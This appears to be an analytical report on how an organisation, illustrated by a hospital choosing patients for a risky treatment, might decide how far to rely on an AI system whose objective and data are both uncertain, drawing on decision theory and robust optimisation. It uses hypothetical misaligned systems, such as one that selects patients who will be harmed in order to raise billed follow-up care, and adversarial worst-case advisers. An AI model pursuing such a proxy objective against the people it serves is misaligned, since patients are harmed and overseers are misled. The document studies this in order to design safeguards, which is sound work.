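# Deciding how far to rely on an AI system when both its objective and its data are uncertain

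## The decision and its two unknowns

An organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions, or to advise on them, must decide how far to rely on it. It can follow the system in everything, ignore it, or do something in between, such as taking its advice only within limits, withholding some of its inputs, or fixing in advance how often it may act. Economists call the organisation or person in this position the principal, and they have studied the problem for decades with human managers and experts in the AI system's role. With AI systems, the principal often knows neither how the data the system will encounter are distributed nor whether the system pursues the principal's objective.

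It can be reasonable to rely on an AI system even if its objective differs from the principal's. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people entrust their investments to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who spend less time on the case than they would like. They do so because the expert's competence outweighs the difference in aims. People who make that judgement have some idea of the expert's competence and aims, but a principal facing a new AI system may know neither.

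### A hospital with a risky treatment

Much of what follows uses a medical example from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026). A hospital has a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Its payoff is the sum or average of scores across patients: +1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. From experience, the hospital knows the base rate p, the share of patients for whom the treatment works, but it cannot tell by itself which patients those are.

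Suppose p = 4/9, one of the values in the paper, and there are 900 patients. The treatment would help 400 of them and harm 500. Treating everyone gives 400 − 500 = −100 and treating no one gives 0. Without the system, the hospital (the principal) would therefore treat no one, and this is its default action.

Now the hospital acquires an AI system that reads scans, genetic markers and clinical notes. A system that picked out exactly the 400 patients who benefit would raise the payoff from 0 to +400, while one with the same freedom that picked out the other 500 would lower it to −500. The hospital has to choose a policy before it learns whether its system is one of these or something in between.

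### One bad list, two explanations

Suppose the hospital lets the system choose 90 of the 900 patients for treatment. Half of the 900 carry a blood marker. In this hospital the treatment works for 2/9 of the carriers (100 of 450) and 2/3 of the others (300 of 450). The system chooses 90 carriers. About 20 of them benefit and 70 are harmed, so the payoff is about −50.

The list could have come from a faithful system with the wrong information (the misinformed system). Its developers trained it on records from another hospital, where carriers did better than other patients, but here carriers do worse. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The same 90 names could also have come from a system that has the local success rates exactly right (the billing system). Its developers trained it to maximise billed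 follow-up care, and failed treatments generate more of that. Doctors can't tell from the list whether the misinformed system or the billing system produced it.

The two systems respond very differently to better data. If the hospital supplies its own outcome records, the misinformed system switches to non-carriers, of whom 60 benefit and 30 do not, and the payoff rises from −50 to +30. The billing system already had these rates, so its payoff stays at −50. If the hospital then adds a test that reveals whether the treatment will work for each patient, the misinformed system finds 90 patients who all benefit (+90), and the billing system finds 90 who all come to harm (−90). The test therefore raises the payoff by 60 points with the misinformed system and lowers it by 40 with the billing system.

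Fudenberg and Liang's model centres on the contrast between ordinary prediction systems and misaligned ones. With an ordinary system, richer inputs improve decisions unless they cause statistical problems such as overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). A misaligned system, one whose effective objective differs from the principal's, can use the same inputs against the principal's objective, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

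Machine-learning researchers had made a similar distinction before the economists did. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concerns agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In an unfamiliar environment, such an agent may stop doing anything useful, or it may keep its skills but use them for something else. One agent that had been rewarded for collecting a coin in a game could still solve new levels but no longer pursued the coin. The paper suggests that the second kind of failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

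*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument about remedies that matches the hospital arithmetic. It concerns a system that plans with two components, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. Better predictions would probably reduce failures caused by incompetence. But if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong end. This is reasoning about a simplified design, not an experimental result, but it is hard to find a flaw in it.

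It is difficult to diagnose which problem a system has. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as one of goals only if the system was capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The billing system was capable of this, unlike the misinformed system, but the hospital couldn't tell that from reading the list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds two complications. A wrong goal may often make a system perform badly in general, so that it looks incompetent. Distribution shift is also the mechanism behind misgeneralised goals, so moving a system to a new hospital could bring out either problem.

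Running the system many times does not settle the question either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the errors of AI models into variance, which is inconsistency from run to run, and bias, which it treats as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. The split is useful because resampling often fixes inconsistent errors. But the misinformed system would choose carriers on every run, so its error would count as bias even though its objective is the same as the hospital's.

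### Risk and ambiguity

The obvious next step is to assign a probability to each unknown and calculate, though theorists have long disputed whether this is always possible. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be described with numerical probabilities, from a kind of uncertainty that cannot. Later theorists replied that people reveal their probabilities through the bets they accept. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this reply its standard form. He proved that anyone whose choices obey a certain set of axioms acts as if assigning probabilities to events and maximising expected utility.

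Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, answered with an urn. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball will come out at random, and a person chooses between bets that pay $100 or nothing:

- a bet on red, or a bet on black;
- a bet on "red or yellow", or a bet on "black or yellow".

People very often choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black is less likely than red, so its probability is below 1/3. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red, because both bets include yellow. The probability of black would then be above 1/3. The choices make sense given what the person knows. The chance of winning is exactly 1/3 for red and exactly 2/3 for "black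 or yellow", but it could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for black and from 1/3 to 1 for "red or yellow".

Ellsberg's evidence about behaviour was informal, since he put hypothetical choices to people he knew, many of them leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, but Savage himself, when last asked, did not. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, was inclined to conclude that people needed more practice in applying the axioms. One can agree with Raiffa about what a rational person should do and still accept that someone facing the urn knows too much to be completely ignorant but too little to settle on a single probability distribution. Ellsberg expected this condition, called ambiguity, wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, as with the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

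The distributions compatible with what the person knows are exactly those that give red probability 1/3, black λ and yellow 2/3 − λ, for some λ between 0 and 2/3. A set like this, which contains everything the principal cannot rule out, is called an ambiguity set.

The hospital's position is much the same before it has outcome records for carriers. It knows the overall base rate of 4/9 and knows that half the patients carry the marker. If the treatment works for a share s of carriers, it must work for a share 8/9 − s of the others, and s can be anything from 0 to 8/9. Treating 90 carriers then yields 90 × (2s − 1), which runs from −90 to +70. If the hospital assumes all values of s are equally likely, the average of s is 4/9 and the expected payoff is −10. It would calculate the same payoff if careful studies had shown the marker to be useless, with s equal to 4/9 exactly, so the expected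 payoff doesn't distinguish between knowing the marker is useless and knowing nothing about it.

The system's objective can be ambiguous in the same way. If the hospital trusts a number for the chance that the system pursues the hospital's objective, that number is the alignment probability, α. It often has little basis for such a number, because the system is new and the hospital has no long record of similar ones. Ellsberg came close to this second unknown. He noted that a subject facing the urn can always ask whether the experimenter has rigged it, and if so, how. The answer depends on what the experimenter is trying to achieve, and the subject could not find it by counting balls in other urns.

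### Four combinations

The principal may or may not have a probability they trust for each unknown, which gives four cases. Recent theory addresses each case, though not all of it is about AI. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a company whose headquarters lets a local manager set the level of investment in a new market. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) discusses advice from an AI system and mentions medical triage as a use. In the table, "known" means that the fact is settled or that the principal is willing to express the uncertainty as one probability distribution.

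| | Objective known | Objective ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| **Data distribution known** | Herrmann and colleagues: the principal puts probabilities on the system's accuracy and on its values, and delegates if the expected result is better. | Dworczak and Smolin: the principal knows how informative the adviser's signals are, but assumes nothing about what a misaligned adviser will report. |
| **Data distribution ambiguous** | He and colleagues: the principal knows by how much the agent's preferred action exceeds its own, but not how often each circumstance will arise. | Fudenberg and Liang: the principal knows neither how the system's inputs relate to success nor whether the system is aligned. |

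The borders between the cells are less sharp than the lines suggest. Dworczak and Smolin take α as known, and only the adviser's conduct in the remaining share of cases stays ambiguous. A 2014 model by Alexander Frankel, cited in *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), fits their cell more strictly because the principal knows the distribution of circumstances and is uncertain only about the agent's preferences. He et al. also treat an extension in which the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias, which moves them towards the bottom right.

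The table records what the principal doesn't know. The AI knows the true distribution in Fudenberg and Liang's model, and the agent observes the circumstances directly in the model of He and colleagues, so neither describes the hospital's system, which was wrong about the data. Herrmann and colleagues allow for such a system, since their agent's beliefs can be inaccurate. The worst case in *Friend or Foe* also covers it indirectly, because Fudenberg and Liang take the minimum over every selection of patients that the hospital's rules permit, and a mistaken selection can do no worse than that minimum. A guarantee from *Delegation without Priors* doesn't cover such mistakes, because it relies on the agent choosing correctly according to its own objective.

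### What a worst case is for

Several of these models let a misaligned system minimise the principal's payoff in order to put a limit on losses. If a policy loses at most 90 against a system that picks the worst possible patients, it loses at most 90 against the billing system, the misinformed system, and any system nobody has thought of. The economists say fairly plainly that they are not predicting that AI systems are hostile. Dworczak and Smolin use the assumption to express the principal's inability to rule out any output of a misaligned system, and He et al. write that the principal "need not literally expect the worst case to occur."

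Limits of this kind let the hospital compare policies without knowing the system's objective. If the system may treat up to 90 patients, the payoff lies between −90 and +90. If it may treat any number, the payoff lies between −500 and +400. The default gives exactly 0. These figures are not forecasts, and the choice of policy depends on how much weight the hospital gives to the bad end of each range. The figures may also be wrong if the facts behind them are wrong. If the treatment actually helps 300 of the 900 patients rather than 400, a system allowed to treat any number could harm 600, more than the hospital's supposed limit of 500. The limit of 90 would still hold, because it depends only on how many patients the system may treat.

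## Writing down what is known about the data and the objective

Before the hospital can work out a best or worst case, it has to write down which possibilities it cannot rule out. It needs one description for the data, covering how the system's inputs might relate to treatment success, and another for the system's objective. Statisticians and economists have standard ways to describe uncertainty about the data. There is much less agreement about how to describe uncertainty about the objective, and that choice alone can determine whether the hospital should use the system.

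### Known totals, unknown overlap

Suppose the hospital knows that 40 of every 100 patients would benefit from treatment, and it has instructed the system to treat exactly 40 of every 100. The base rate p and the treatment rate r are then both 0.4. The hospital doesn't know the overlap, which is the number of treated patients who would benefit.

The overlap cannot exceed 40, because the system treats only 40 people. It can be as low as 0, because the system could choose all 40 from the 60 patients who would not benefit. If the overlap is x, the hospital gains x points from correct treatments and loses 40 − x from wrong ones, so its payoff is 2x − 40, which ranges from −40 to +40 per 100 patients, or from −0.4 to +0.4 per patient.

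The same reasoning works for any two totals. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of p and r. The system leaves a share 1 − r untreated, and at most that share of the population can be beneficiaries who miss out. The remaining beneficiaries, p − (1 − r), must be among the treated whenever this number is positive. So:

max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(p, r), and payoff per patient = 2 × overlap − r.

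These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If p and r are both 0.7, the overlap is at least 0.4, and even the worst list yields 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1. But treating everyone would have yielded 0.4, so the worst list still leaves the hospital 0.3 worse off.

Fixing the hospital's treatment rate matters. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang work through a 40% base rate without this restriction. The system sees an attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and it reports how often treatment works in each. The hospital then treats any group with a reported success rate of at least one half. Suppose everyone in the smaller group would benefit and no one in the larger group would. A misaligned system can report a success rate of zero for the smaller group and 2/3 for the larger. The hospital can't detect the false report by checking it against the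 base rate, because 2/3 of 60% is 40%. It treats the whole 60%, all of whom come to harm, and its payoff is −0.6, while the best case is still +0.4.

Econometricians call this kind of reasoning partial identification. The data confine the quantity of interest to a range but don't determine its exact value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the idea behind Fréchet's bounds to the logician George Boole in 1854, and dates the formal analysis of partial identification to work by Charles Manski in 1989. One common application is ecological inference, in which a researcher knows totals for a population and wants rates for a subgroup. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) gives the example of public records that contain the overall rates of obesity and liver cirrhosis but not the rate of cirrhosis among obese people.

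The totals narrow the possible success rates less for a small subgroup than for a large one. If 10 of the hospital's 100 patients carry a genetic marker, anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 40 who benefit, so the base rate gives no information about carriers. Among the 90 non-carriers, between 30 and 40 must benefit, a success rate of 33% to 44%. The lack of information about small groups is a problem because much of the appeal of an AI system is its ability to pick them out.

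Ranges derived this way are often too wide to use. *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (2022) tries to work out average outcomes for narrowly defined kinds of patient from trial reports that give results for broader subgroups. The ranges were typically wide, and some were essentially uninformative. The paper narrows them by adding a credible assumption about how much outcomes can vary between groups. For instance, if half the hospital's patients carry the marker and only the 40% base rate is known, the success rate for carriers could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. If doctors are confident that carriers and non-carriers differ by at most 10 percentage points, the range shrinks to 35–45%.

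Some evidence suggests that such assumptions can work. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) tested a method of this kind on data where the true answer was known. For most of the selected data sets, the added assumptions gave much narrower ranges that still contained the true value. The hospital would need to check whether its case resembles the ones where the assumptions worked.

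Even the base rate may be less certain than it looks, because a hospital usually learns what a treatment does only for the patients who received it. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses Manski's bounds, which fill in the missing outcomes first as all failures and then as all successes. Suppose doctors have treated 30 of every 100 patients, and 18 of those benefited. The base rate is then 18% if the treatment would have failed for the other 70, and 88% if it would have worked for all of them. A hospital that wants to take 40% as a fact needs better evidence, such as a randomised trial.

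### Limits on what an input can reveal

Fudenberg and Liang keep the known totals (group sizes and base rates) and add success-probability bounds, which are the lowest and highest chances of success that any value of the system's inputs can indicate. Their ambiguity set contains every joint distribution that matches the totals and respects the bounds. If the bounds are 0 and 1, only the totals restrict the set.

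It isn't obvious where a hospital would get such bounds. Fudenberg and Liang let the principal choose them freely and leave open how to derive them from real inputs. To know that no scan can indicate a success rate below 20%, the hospital would seem to need to know how scans relate to success, which it doesn't know.

The hospital can get around this by adding noise. It could give the system the correct scan for a random half of its patients and a randomly drawn patient's scan for the other half, without marking which is which. A scan that would have indicated certain failure then indicates a 20% success rate (half of 0% plus half of the 40% base rate), and one that would have indicated certain success indicates 70%. The success rate indicated by any scan stays between these bounds however scans relate to success, provided the system has no other records that would let it work out whose scan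 it is.

With 40 places for 100 patients, the best possible list now contains 28 people who benefit and 12 who don't, a payoff of +16, because the 60 untreated patients must include at least 12 beneficiaries (20% of 60). The worst list contains 8 who benefit and 32 who don't, a payoff of −24. The original range was −40 to +40, so the noise has removed 24 points of possible gain but only 16 of possible loss. A hospital should therefore not assume that every restriction on inputs is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Liang find that the best bounds are tight on at most one side.

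### Distance from a reference

A principal with plenty of data from somewhere else can instead describe its uncertainty by taking the distribution in those data as a reference and including every distribution within a certain distance, or radius, of it. This is a standard approach in distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that chooses decisions by their worst case over such a set of distributions, called an ambiguity set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives two main ways to measure the distance.

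One measure of the distance between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a reference P and an alternative Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]. Suppose 70% of the patients the system selected at the hospital where it was trained benefited from treatment. A success rate of 50%, at which treating these patients is no better than leaving them untreated, lies at a distance of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. If the radius, meaning the largest distance allowed from the reference, is below 0.087, following the system is guaranteed to beat the default of treating no one. Above 0.087, there is no such guarantee. Few people have any intuition about a radius of 0.087, so it is easier to work out the break-even success rate first and then ask doctors whether a fall from 70% to 50% is plausible.

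Kullback–Leibler sets suit a hospital that expects the same kinds of patients in different proportions. They cannot represent new kinds of patients, because the divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under P. If the training hospital treated nobody over 80, every distribution in the set gives patients over 80 zero probability.

The Wasserstein distance allows for new cases. It measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Suppose age is the only input and the radius is half a year. Then the patients at the new hospital could all be six months older than those at the training hospital, or one in 100 could be 50 years older. The principal has to decide how to measure distance between cases, which with several inputs includes deciding how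 many years of age are equivalent to a given difference in blood pressure.

Both distances have the advantage that the radius can shrink to zero as the principal becomes more confident in the reference. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) contrasts them with the moment sets of earlier research, which fix only features such as the average. Moment sets always include implausible distributions that ample data could rule out.

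*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists the usual methods for choosing the radius. Concentration inequalities give a radius that covers the sampling error for a given amount of data, but it can be larger than necessary. Bootstrap methods resample the data repeatedly to measure how much the results vary, and validation methods test which radius works well on held-out data.

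These methods mostly address how well a sample represents its population, which is only part of the hospital's problem. Ten times as many records from the training hospital would justify a smaller radius for sampling error, but they would not show how the new hospital differs. The distances between hospitals that already use similar systems would be a better guide. The new hospital could choose a radius large enough to cover nearly all of those distances.

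### A reference plus an arbitrary share

Sometimes most cases resemble the reference but a few could be anything. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model for this, now called Huber contamination. The ambiguity set contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the reference, ε is a small share and Q can be any distribution.

If 70% of the selected patients benefit in the reference, the payoff per treated patient is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If ε is 10%, the worst case is that treatment harms every patient in the arbitrary share, and the payoff falls to 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.26. The worst-case payoff stays positive until ε reaches about 29%.

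The principal has to specify whether ε applies to the records or to future cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes Huber's model as one of contaminated data, in which the records mix the true distribution with an arbitrary one. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) deals with contamination in future cases. Suppose the records show a 70% success rate. If 10% of the records are junk, the true rate is between 67% and 78%. If the records are sound but 10% of future patients are unlike any before, the future rate is between 63% and 73%. An audit of the records can help to set ε when the records are contaminated. It can't when the contamination is in future cases, so the hospital needs to estimate how often it sees kinds of patients missing from the records.

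The hospital's scores cannot fall below −1 per patient, which keeps the worst case finite. If losses are unbounded, letting even 1% of the probability be distributed arbitrarily makes the worst case infinite, so the principal has to restrict where that share can fall. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* does this by identifying a region that holds most of the probability, confining the arbitrary share to that region, and separately limiting the losses outside it.

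### Four descriptions of the objective

Dworczak and Smolin describe a system's objective in much the way that Huber described data. With probability α, the adviser is aligned and reports its information truthfully. Otherwise it may report anything. For each policy, the principal calculates

α × (payoff if the reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (payoff under the worst possible reports).

The principal must also know how skilled the adviser is. The misaligned adviser receives the same signals as the aligned one. In the example of the hospital with 40 places for 100 patients, if the system can identify every beneficiary, the expected payoff is 40α − 40(1 − α), which is positive when α is above 1/2. If it has only the noisy scans, the expected payoff is 16α − 24(1 − α), which is positive when α is above 0.6. A less skilled system does less damage when it is misaligned, but here the hospital needs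 more confidence in its alignment before using it.

A principal who cannot justify a single value of α may be able to justify an interval. If α lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the system can identify every beneficiary, the expected payoff is between −8 and +24. A principal who cares only about the worst case can use the lower end, because a higher α never reduces the payoff in the formula. The interval's width matters most when the interval contains the break-even value. In Dworczak and Smolin's model with two possible states, such as sick and healthy, a principal who maximises the guaranteed payoff should ignore the adviser at any α up to 1/2. Someone who is sure that α is between 0.1 and 0.4 therefore has no reason to refine the estimate. Tests can narrow an interval that straddles 1/2, if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Using an interval for α does not change the assumption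 about skill.

*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) describes the objective as a set of possible utility functions. The principal knows which action the agent would take if it were free to choose, but not how the agent ranks the other actions. The main restriction on these functions is that utility falls as the action moves away from the agent's favourite in any direction.

Suppose a dosing system would give a patient 80 mg, but the hospital permits only 20 to 60 mg. Every utility function in the set leads to 60 mg, whereas an arbitrary system might give 20 mg. If the hospital also permits 100 mg, it can no longer tell whether the system will choose 60 or 100. In general, the system may choose any permitted action that has no other permitted action on the straight line between it and the action the system would choose without restrictions. The choice is harder to predict when the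 system sets both the dose and the length of treatment. A cap on the dose may cause it to change the length too, even if it and the hospital had agreed on the length.

This description fits a system that the principal has watched operating without restrictions. Alonso and colleagues point out that learning the rest of the system's preferences would take repeated observations of the same decision problem. They also allow for a principal who knows only that the system's favourite action lies within some set, which the principal can enlarge if the system's unrestricted behaviour has varied. They assume that the system observes the true state and always picks the permitted action it likes best, so the set doesn't cover a system that wants the right dose but misreads the chart.

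In the extreme case, the principal knows the motive, so the set contains a single utility function. Dworczak and Smolin cite several models of this kind, including some in which a misaligned sender wants to push beliefs upwards regardless of the truth. Such a model might suit a system from a vendor that earns a fee for every treatment.

The fourth description is a mixture of objectives. The system maximises w times the hospital's payoff plus (1 − w) times something else, where w is between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Liang suggest this to formalise "partial alignment" and leave it for future work. For example, if the other objective is follow-up revenue, worth 1 for each failed treatment and 0 for each success, the system scores a patient who benefits at w and a patient who doesn't at −w + (1 − w) = 1 − 2w. It therefore prefers patients who benefit if w is above 1/3. With perfect information and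 40 places, the hospital's payoff is −40 for any w below 1/3 and +40 for any w above it, so a system with a w of 0.4 does as well as a perfectly aligned one.

The weight w alone doesn't determine which patients the system chooses. If each failure brings in revenue worth 3 instead of 1, w has to exceed 3/5 before the system chooses the right patients. A principal who uses this description must estimate the weight, what the other objective is, and how large its payoffs are. If revenue varied from patient to patient, the system would switch patients gradually as w rose, rather than all at a single value.

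A mixture of objectives doesn't describe the system's skill, so the principal has to specify that separately. Herrmann and colleagues use separate beliefs about the agent's values and accuracy, and add a third about its reach, meaning the options it has that the principal lacks. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the system always knows the true distribution, because they are interested in a potentially sophisticated AI rather than one that makes noisy errors. For an ordinary system, this assumption makes the best case too good and the worst case too bad. A faithful but mediocre system will not find all 40 beneficiaries, so a principal who gives weight to the +40 is relying on skill the system may not have.

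### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A principal who chooses by the worst case over a very wide set nearly always ends up with the default. The hospital in the Kullback–Leibler example rejects a system with a 70% success rate once its radius passes 0.087. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves more generally that, for any given decision, the worst-case value never rises as the permitted disturbance grows. Shrinking the set therefore never worsens the guarantee, even when there is no good reason to shrink it, so a better guarantee is no evidence that the smaller set is right.

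However, a principal who also gives weight to the best case can become bolder as the set grows. Suppose the hospital gives the best case a weight of 60% and the worst case 40%. It then values the system at 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = +8 with unrestricted inputs, but at 0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 24 = 0 with the noisy scans. The hospital therefore values the system more when it knows less about what the inputs can reveal.

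A set that is too narrow gives a false guarantee. Suppose the hospital chooses a radius of 0.05 around the 70% success rate. The lowest rate in its set is about 55%, so it expects to gain at least 0.1 per treated patient. But suppose the patients the system favours are the carriers of the blood marker from the earlier example, for whom treatment works only 2/9 of the time. The hospital then loses 0.56 per treated patient. The true rate is at a distance of about 0.49 from the reference, nearly ten times the radius. Only an extremely cautious statistician would have chosen a radius that large. The hospital would have benefited more from consulting a doctor who knew that the marker can work in opposite directions at different hospitals.

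### How bad should a misaligned system be?

A principal who does not rule out any output from a misaligned system, and who judges policies by their worst case, is in effect treating the system as an adversary. Dworczak and Smolin defend this caution because misalignment can take several forms, and it is unclear what these imply for the principal's decision. They add that in some settings there really is an adversary, for example when an enemy can intercept and alter messages between allies.

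One objection is that many plausible errors are much milder. To score −40, a system must identify the patients who won't benefit and select only them. That requires both excellent information and an objective directly opposed to the hospital's. The vendor's system has the objective of treating as many people as possible, which doesn't favor any patient over another once the hospital has fixed the number at 40. If it picks at random, about 16 patients benefit and 24 don't, for a payoff of −8. Fudenberg and Liang also mention systems trained on a measurable proxy for the true goal. Developers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal, so such a system may well do better than chance.

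The difference can change the decision. If a misaligned system scores −40, the hospital needs α to be above 1/2. If it scores −8, the hospital needs 40α − 8(1 − α) > 0, which holds for any α above 1/6. A hospital that puts α at 0.3 would therefore reject the system under the first description and accept it under the second. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is even harsher because Nature and the misaligned AI act together, so the inputs are as informative as the bounds allow just when the system would misuse them. They acknowledge this coupling and suggest separating the two in future work.

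Plausible errors also tend to be correlated, since they share a cause such as a bad proxy or a marker that works differently in the new hospital. This partly supports the objection, because errors with a common cause follow a pattern. Doctors who find that a system favours carriers can stop worrying about most of the other lists it might have produced.

But correlation means that losses occur together. Suppose α is 0.9 and the hospital uses the system on ten groups of 100 patients. If each group had its own independent chance of a misaligned system, the total would usually be close to its expected value of 320. If a single system serves all ten groups, the expected value is still 320, but the total is either +400 or −400. A principal who looks only at expected payoffs will miss this difference, even though a hospital that could survive an occasional bad group might not survive ten in a row.

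The adversarial assumption seems right for setting limits on irreversible losses, where the hospital wants a figure that holds whatever the cause. It is too crude for deciding whether to use a system when the hospital has good evidence about how such systems usually fail. The hospital can then use Huber's approach, building a reference model from the failures it understands and reserving some probability for arbitrary behaviour. Suppose it thinks the system is equally likely to be aligned (+40) or to choose patients at random (−8), which gives an average of +16. It then allows a 10% chance of something it hasn't thought of, valued at −40, so the expected value is 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 40 = +10.4. This calculation gives the system a 0.45 probability of being aligned. If the hospital treated the remaining 0.55 as adversarial, the expected value would be −4 and it would reject the system.

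## Choosing a decision rule

Once the hospital has listed the possibilities it cannot rule out, it needs a rule for choosing between policies that do well under some of them and badly under others. Economists and statisticians have proposed several. Most come with axioms, which are conditions a person's choices must satisfy for the rule to describe them. The rules can give very different answers from the same facts, and a small forecasting problem makes the differences easy to calculate. The calculation is new to this report and is meant as an illustration.

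### A forecast with an unreliable adviser

The hospital wants to forecast whether a treatment will work for one patient. The answer is 1 if it will and 0 if it won't, and the two are equally likely. The hospital forecasts a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of its error, so a forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of 1/4 whether or not the treatment works.

An AI system acts as adviser. It receives a signal that is right with probability q, which lies somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95. With probability α, somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the system is aligned and reports its signal. Otherwise it reports the opposite. The report is right if an aligned system has a correct signal or a misaligned one has a wrong signal, which happens with probability

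αq + (1 − α)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)(2q − 1).

The last term, k = (α − 1/2)(2q − 1), measures how much better the report is than a coin toss. It ranges from 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the report is right between 54% and 86% of the time.

After hearing the report, the hospital moves its forecast a distance t from 1/2 towards the reported answer. Its error is 1/2 − t if the report is right and 1/2 + t if it is wrong. The expected loss is

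(1/2 + k)(1/2 − t)² + (1/2 − k)(1/2 + t)² = 1/4 − 2kt + t².

The hospital saves 2kt − t² compared with ignoring the adviser. The saving is largest when t = k, so a hospital that knew α and q would set t = (α − 1/2)(2q − 1). If the hospital knows only the ranges of α and q, the rules give different values of t.

### Expected utility with one prior

Savage's answer is to settle on a single probability distribution P over the possible states s, called a prior, and to choose the policy d with the highest expected utility:

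Σ P(s) × u(d, s).

If the hospital treats α and q as independent and every value in each range as equally likely, the average of α − 1/2 is 0.25 and the average of 2q − 1 is 0.65. Because the saving rises in proportion to k, only the average of k matters, and the best t is that average, 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625.

The case for this rule is that each of its axioms looks reasonable on its own. The most important is the sure-thing principle: if two bets pay the same in some event, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between them. People who make Ellsberg's choices violate it, because his second pair of bets differs from the first only in the amount both bets pay if the ball is yellow. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a later version of the theory that replaces the principle with an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, someone who prefers bet f to bet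 g must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, whatever bet h is.

The rule also works well when information arrives over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, stress that in Savage's theory only facts change a person's beliefs, not tastes, past spending or abandoned plans. Free information can therefore never make a Bayesian (someone who follows this rule) worse off in expectation, since they can always act as they would have without it.

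### Maxmin and the axiom it gives up

A principal who cannot settle on one distribution can keep the whole ambiguity set C and choose the policy with the highest value of

min over P in C of U(d, P),

where U(d, P) is the expected payoff of policy d if P is the true distribution. For any positive t, the hospital's worst case is k = 0.04. Its guaranteed saving is 0.08t − t², which is largest at t = 0.04. It forecasts 0.54 after a report of 1 and 0.46 after a report of 0.

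Abraham Wald used a worst-case criterion in statistics decades before economists gave this version its axioms. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices follow the maxmin rule for some set C exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. The person can compare any two options, and does so consistently. Their preferences have no sudden jumps, and they rank an option that is at least as good in every state as at least as good overall. The Bayesian theory shares these conditions but also includes the independence axiom, which maxmin gives up.

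Two bets on the adviser show why it fails. Bet A pays $1 if the report is right and has an expected value between 54 and 86 cents. Bet B pays $1 if the report is wrong and has an expected value between 14 and 46 cents. A maxmin principal prefers a certain 20 cents to bet B. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the principal gets their choice (heads) or bet A (tails). If the choice is 20 cents, the worst-case value of the gamble is half of 20 plus half of 54, or 37 cents. If the choice is bet B, the principal has an even chance of winning $1 whether the report is right or wrong, which is worth 50 cents. The preference reverses, even though the tails prize is the same in both gambles, because bet A offsets the uncertainty in bet B, while a certain 20 cents has no uncertainty to offset.

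Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with certainty-independence, which requires consistency only when the common prize h is constant and so cannot hedge anything. They also add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a random mixture of two options must be at least as good as either one if the person is indifferent between them. The axiom is reasonable for someone who values hedging.

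The theorem gives less support to extreme caution than it may appear to. It takes a person's choices as given and finds a set C that fits them. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) points out that this set reflects taste as well as information, so someone whose evidence is consistent with many distributions may consider the worst case over only some of them. The axioms therefore don't require the hospital to use the worst case over every distribution it cannot rule out. Gilboa and Marinacci note that doing so can seem "almost paranoid", since nothing suggests that the probabilities are chosen to harm the decision-maker.

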